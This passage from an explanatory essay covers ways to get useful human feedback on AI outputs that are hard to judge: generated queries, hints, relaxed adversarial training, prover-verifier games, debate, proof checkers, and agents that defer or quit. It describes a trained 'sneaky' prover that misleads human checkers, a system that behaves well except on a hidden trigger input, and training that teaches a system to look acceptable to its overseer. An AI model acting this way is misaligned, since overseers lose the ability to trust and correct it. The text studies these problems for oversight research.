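The program uses four versions of $J$, which respectively favour behaviour that several reward models disagree about, that the current reward model rates very highly, that it rates very low, and that is unlike anything labeled so far. The second version is the most relevant to preference feedback because it shows people what the reward model overrates before a system acts on those ratings. In a simple navigation task, the reward model had been trained on good locations up and to the right of the starting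 point, and wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The program therefore requested labels for the far corner, which showed that nothing good was there and corrected the error.

In this task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe location without visiting any, while systems trained by two other methods got caught in the unsafe area 75% of the time. The researchers had deliberately placed that area where those systems would rarely encounter it during training.

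The results are little evidence of whether people can answer such questions, because simulated users supplied all the labels. In a task with handwritten digits, the simulated user was a classifier that could label any image. Somewhat unrealistic images improved learning there, much as blended inputs helped Baum and Lang when a machine did the labeling. Lang and Baum's later experience with people suggests that human answers to ambiguous digits would be less useful. In a car-racing game, the most realistic questions worked best even with a simulated user.

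Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena and, in one version, avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn to generate realistic video of it. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

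The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those were mistakes by contractors during exploration. People could therefore interpret generated video well enough to label it, at least when the video was good and the criterion was simple. The contractors had instructions to base the curve on the distance to the nearest visible apple, with negative values near danger. An agent that only maximized these ratings would have stayed beside an apple instead of eating it, so the researchers added a bonus for eating.

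Reddy and colleagues note that realistic questions don't help if the task is too complex to judge. A person might understand every part of a city's public transport plan and still not know whether it is good.

### Do hints help people perceive, or tell them what to say?

Some inputs become interpretable once people have the right context. Corcoran, Perera and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses*, using recordings of sentences distorted to be hard to understand. Nineteen people heard each recording and rated its clarity. They then saw the correct text, a different sentence with a similar length and structure, or a row of hash symbols, and heard the recording again. The correct text made the recording sound much clearer, but the wrong text helped no more than the hash symbols.

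Participants could say whether the text matched the recording about 95% of the time, even though some recordings still sounded unclear to them. This suggests that the text did more than tell them what they were supposed to hear. The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity and tried to reconstruct from it how the loudness of the recording rose and fell. The reconstruction was more accurate after the correct text, which suggests that people were processing the sound itself better.

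If the mistakes (5% of answers) were split evenly between correct and wrong texts, each answer would give about 0.71 bits of information about whether the text matched. People who can't transcribe a recording may therefore still be able to check a transcript.

A hint can also lead people to the answer it suggests, even when that answer is wrong. In *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content*, Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer (2014) used song clips that radio stations had broadcast because they are easy to mishear. They showed 23 German speakers the misheard lyrics, then played the clips again without them. Participants reported hearing the wrong words on 42.6% of trials with German songs and 33.5% of trials with English songs that sounded like German phrases. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary speech, because the clips were chosen for being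 easy to mishear and participants knew what the researchers were looking for. The rates also include slight mishearing, and participants reported strong mishearing on only 15% and 11% of trials, respectively.

The misheard lyrics sound like the real ones, whereas Corcoran and colleagues' wrong sentences only had a similar structure. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* reports that text which partly matches the sound makes speech seem moderately clear, even on trials where listeners said that the text matched. According to *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, people correctly report what they hear in quiet but rely more on the context of the sentence in background noise. A wrong hint is therefore most likely to mislead people if it nearly fits an input they can barely perceive. A mistaken explanation of an AI system's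 output will often be a hint of this kind, since it can fit everything the labeler can check.

Vaguer hints have less certain effects. In one experiment, people told to expect paranormal recordings heard more voices in ambiguous sounds, but a larger study, *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia*, found no such difference.

Developers can test a hint by sometimes giving people a wrong one that fits the input almost as well. If people accept both equally often, their answers depend on the hint rather than the input. Developers can also test whether practice with hints helps people interpret new inputs without hints. *Want to quickly adapt to distorted speech and become a better listener?* describes experiments by Davis and colleagues in which people learned to identify distorted speech equally well from written text and from a clear recording.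 They didn't learn when the sentences contained made-up words, so the hints seem to have worked by connecting the sounds to words people already knew.

### Asking about a description

Nobody can produce some of the inputs that matter in advance, so developers can't show them to people. Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI system that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of a particular huge number. The system can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but developers who can't factor the number can't write a test that contains them. Somebody may then publish the factors after the system is in use.

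Christiano suggested asking about a description of the inputs that people cannot interpret. Evan Hubinger later developed this approach under the name *relaxed adversarial training*. An adversary program searches for a description, such as "the input contains the factors of this number", of a situation in which the system might do something unacceptable. An overseer judges whether the system would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the system if so.

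A very broad description, such as "any input on which the system does something terrible", would be useless because every system would fail on it. Hubinger therefore weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to apply once the system is in use, and estimates the chance of unacceptable behaviour as

$$\max_\alpha \; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha).$$

If a description applies to one input in 1,000 and the system would misbehave on 90% of those, the estimated chance of misbehavior is 0.0009. The true chance can't be lower, but it can be higher, because the system might also misbehave on inputs the description doesn't cover.

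The hard part is the overseer's judgment, because reading a description of an input that nobody can write doesn't tell a person what a system would do on it. Hubinger's overseer would have help from the system itself and from tools for examining its internal workings, and he argues that progress on such tools is essential. Training could also teach the system to look acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger accepts this as one of the main concerns, but hopes that the overseer's judgment only has to be reliable until the system becomes capable of deception. The approach is still a proposal, and no experiments have shown how well it would work.

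Descriptions may be more immediately useful for questions about what people want. Someone who can't follow 5,000 lines of an AI agent's activity log can still say whether the agent should ever send customers' records to an outside address. But a description can hide the difficult part of a question. The agent has to know which files the user no longer needs, even though almost everyone would agree that it may delete them.

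### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can try to make the output easier to judge instead of changing the question. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check.

The training alternates between the two models. The smaller one, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger one, the *prover*, then learns to play two roles. Its reward is highest when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect solution in the sneaky role. In the next round, the verifier learns from both kinds of solution. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect solution from the sneaky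 one.

Although the training didn't use human ratings, people working under a time limit judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. But when the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions became hard for people to evaluate.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method produces a model that is also good at misleading people. Because researchers know these solutions are wrong, they could use them as difficult test items for labelers. But anyone using the model would have to be sure that it stayed in its helpful role. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce for work that people can't judge.

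Training the model to write readable solutions made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee divide the work between two models to avoid this loss of accuracy. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and a separate *translator* learns to rewrite its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee point out that this model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which might explain part of the difference.

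Kim and Lee report that translation made the text shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people find it easier to check. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of the test problems. A perfect verifier would reject all of those solutions, but the tidier version might mislead a person. Kim and Lee reduce the translator's reward if it makes a wrong answer especially convincing.

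A translation also doesn't have to describe how the solver found its answer, so it may not help people who read a model's reasoning for signs of harmful plans.

### Critiques and debates

A second model can also help by looking for faults. A labeler may not know whether a long program is correct, but if the model reports a failure on an empty list, she can run the program on one to check. In a *debate*, two people or models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Both methods assume that recognising a good argument or objection is easier than finding one.

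The evidence on debate up to 2024, which Kirchner and colleagues review, is mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better with a debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and found that the models' debates helped both people and weaker models.

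Most of these experiments used questions about a fictional story that only the debaters could see. The debaters supported their answers mainly with quotations, which the experimenters verified. A short quotation could therefore often give the judge the information she lacked. But if a judge doesn't understand an advanced proof, even an accurate quotation from it may mean nothing to her. Debate seems most likely to help when the disagreement depends on something the judge can check.

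This may also explain why labelers did so badly in Wen and colleagues' reading task. They saw one argument for one answer, as in consultancy, and some of its quotations were invented. An opponent could have pointed that out, but the negative result from 2022 shows that adding an opponent isn't always enough, especially if the judge is short of time.

Critics can also be wrong. If a critic misses the same bugs as the model that wrote the program, the labeler may take the lack of criticism as evidence that the program works. A critic may also report a bug that doesn't exist and lead the labeler to reject a good program. Developers can measure both problems by testing critics on correct programs as well as on programs with known bugs.

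### When a proof checker can replace the labeler

For some questions, no person needs to judge the output. Both studies of mathematics problems used a program to compare each final answer with the known correct answer. This checks the answer but not the reasoning behind it.

A proof checker such as Lean can check the reasoning too. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. If somebody wrote the 3,000-line proof in Lean's language, the labeler would not need to follow it.

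People would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $a - b$ is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A statement can also be trivially true. For example, every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. Both statements have correct proofs, but someone who read only an informal summary of either result could badly misunderstand it.

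Checking the statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof, although the definitions it relies on may be long. People can test a definition much as they test labelers, by proving that familiar examples satisfy it and that things it should exclude do not. Such tests would catch a definition of "prime" that includes 1 or leaves out 2. They may still miss a mistake that affects only unusual cases, particularly if everyone who reads the definition makes the same assumption.

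Formal verification works only where people can say exactly what they want. A checker can prove that a program always returns a sorted list, but it can't prove that a letter is tactful, because nobody has a formal definition of tact.

### When nobody can tell

If nobody can give an informative answer, developers have to decide what a system should do without one. The decision depends partly on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose that wrongly approving an output does 20 times as much harm as correctly approving one does good, and that rejecting an output does no harm. Approving an output is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is good is above 20/21, or about 95%. A label that is no better than a coin toss adds no evidence, so approval is justified only if there are other strong reasons to trust the output.

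Plaut describes several experiments in which a system asks for help or stops when a situation is unfamiliar. In one, an agent was trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running right. Its training was compatible with either goal, reaching the coin or running right, so the researchers let it hand control to a mentor.

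The difficulty was knowing when to ask. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. The two best methods were asking whenever the agent wasn't confident about its next action and giving it a fixed chance of asking at every step. The second method made the agent more likely to ask when a level was taking a long time. Plaut notes that it worked only because running to the wall was harmless. If pursuing the wrong goal had been dangerous, help could have come too late.

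In another experiment, Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. A shorter instruction that only mentioned the option to quit raised the safety score by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment did not test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the emphasis on safety rather than the option to quit.

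Plaut and colleagues have also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes can't be undone. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how much a new situation differs from earlier ones, and that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones.

It also assumes that the mentor knows what to do. If the situation is as strange to the mentor as it is to the agent, asking for help only produces another uninformative label. Plaut and Liaw therefore analyse an agent without a mentor, which takes a fallback action when a situation differs too much from its training, and cautiously learns the limits of its abilities. This requires a fallback that people already know to be safe. Stopping is usually safe for a robot that makes coffee, but not for a car on a motorway.

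A reward model also can't decline to score an output, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every one. If developers leave uninterpretable outputs out of its training data, the model will still score them by extrapolating from the outputs that people labelled, and those scores won't necessarily be neutral. To treat uninterpretable outputs cautiously, developers would need a separate way to recognise them and a rule for scoring them. One such rule is a fixed low score, but this would also discourage any good outputs among them.
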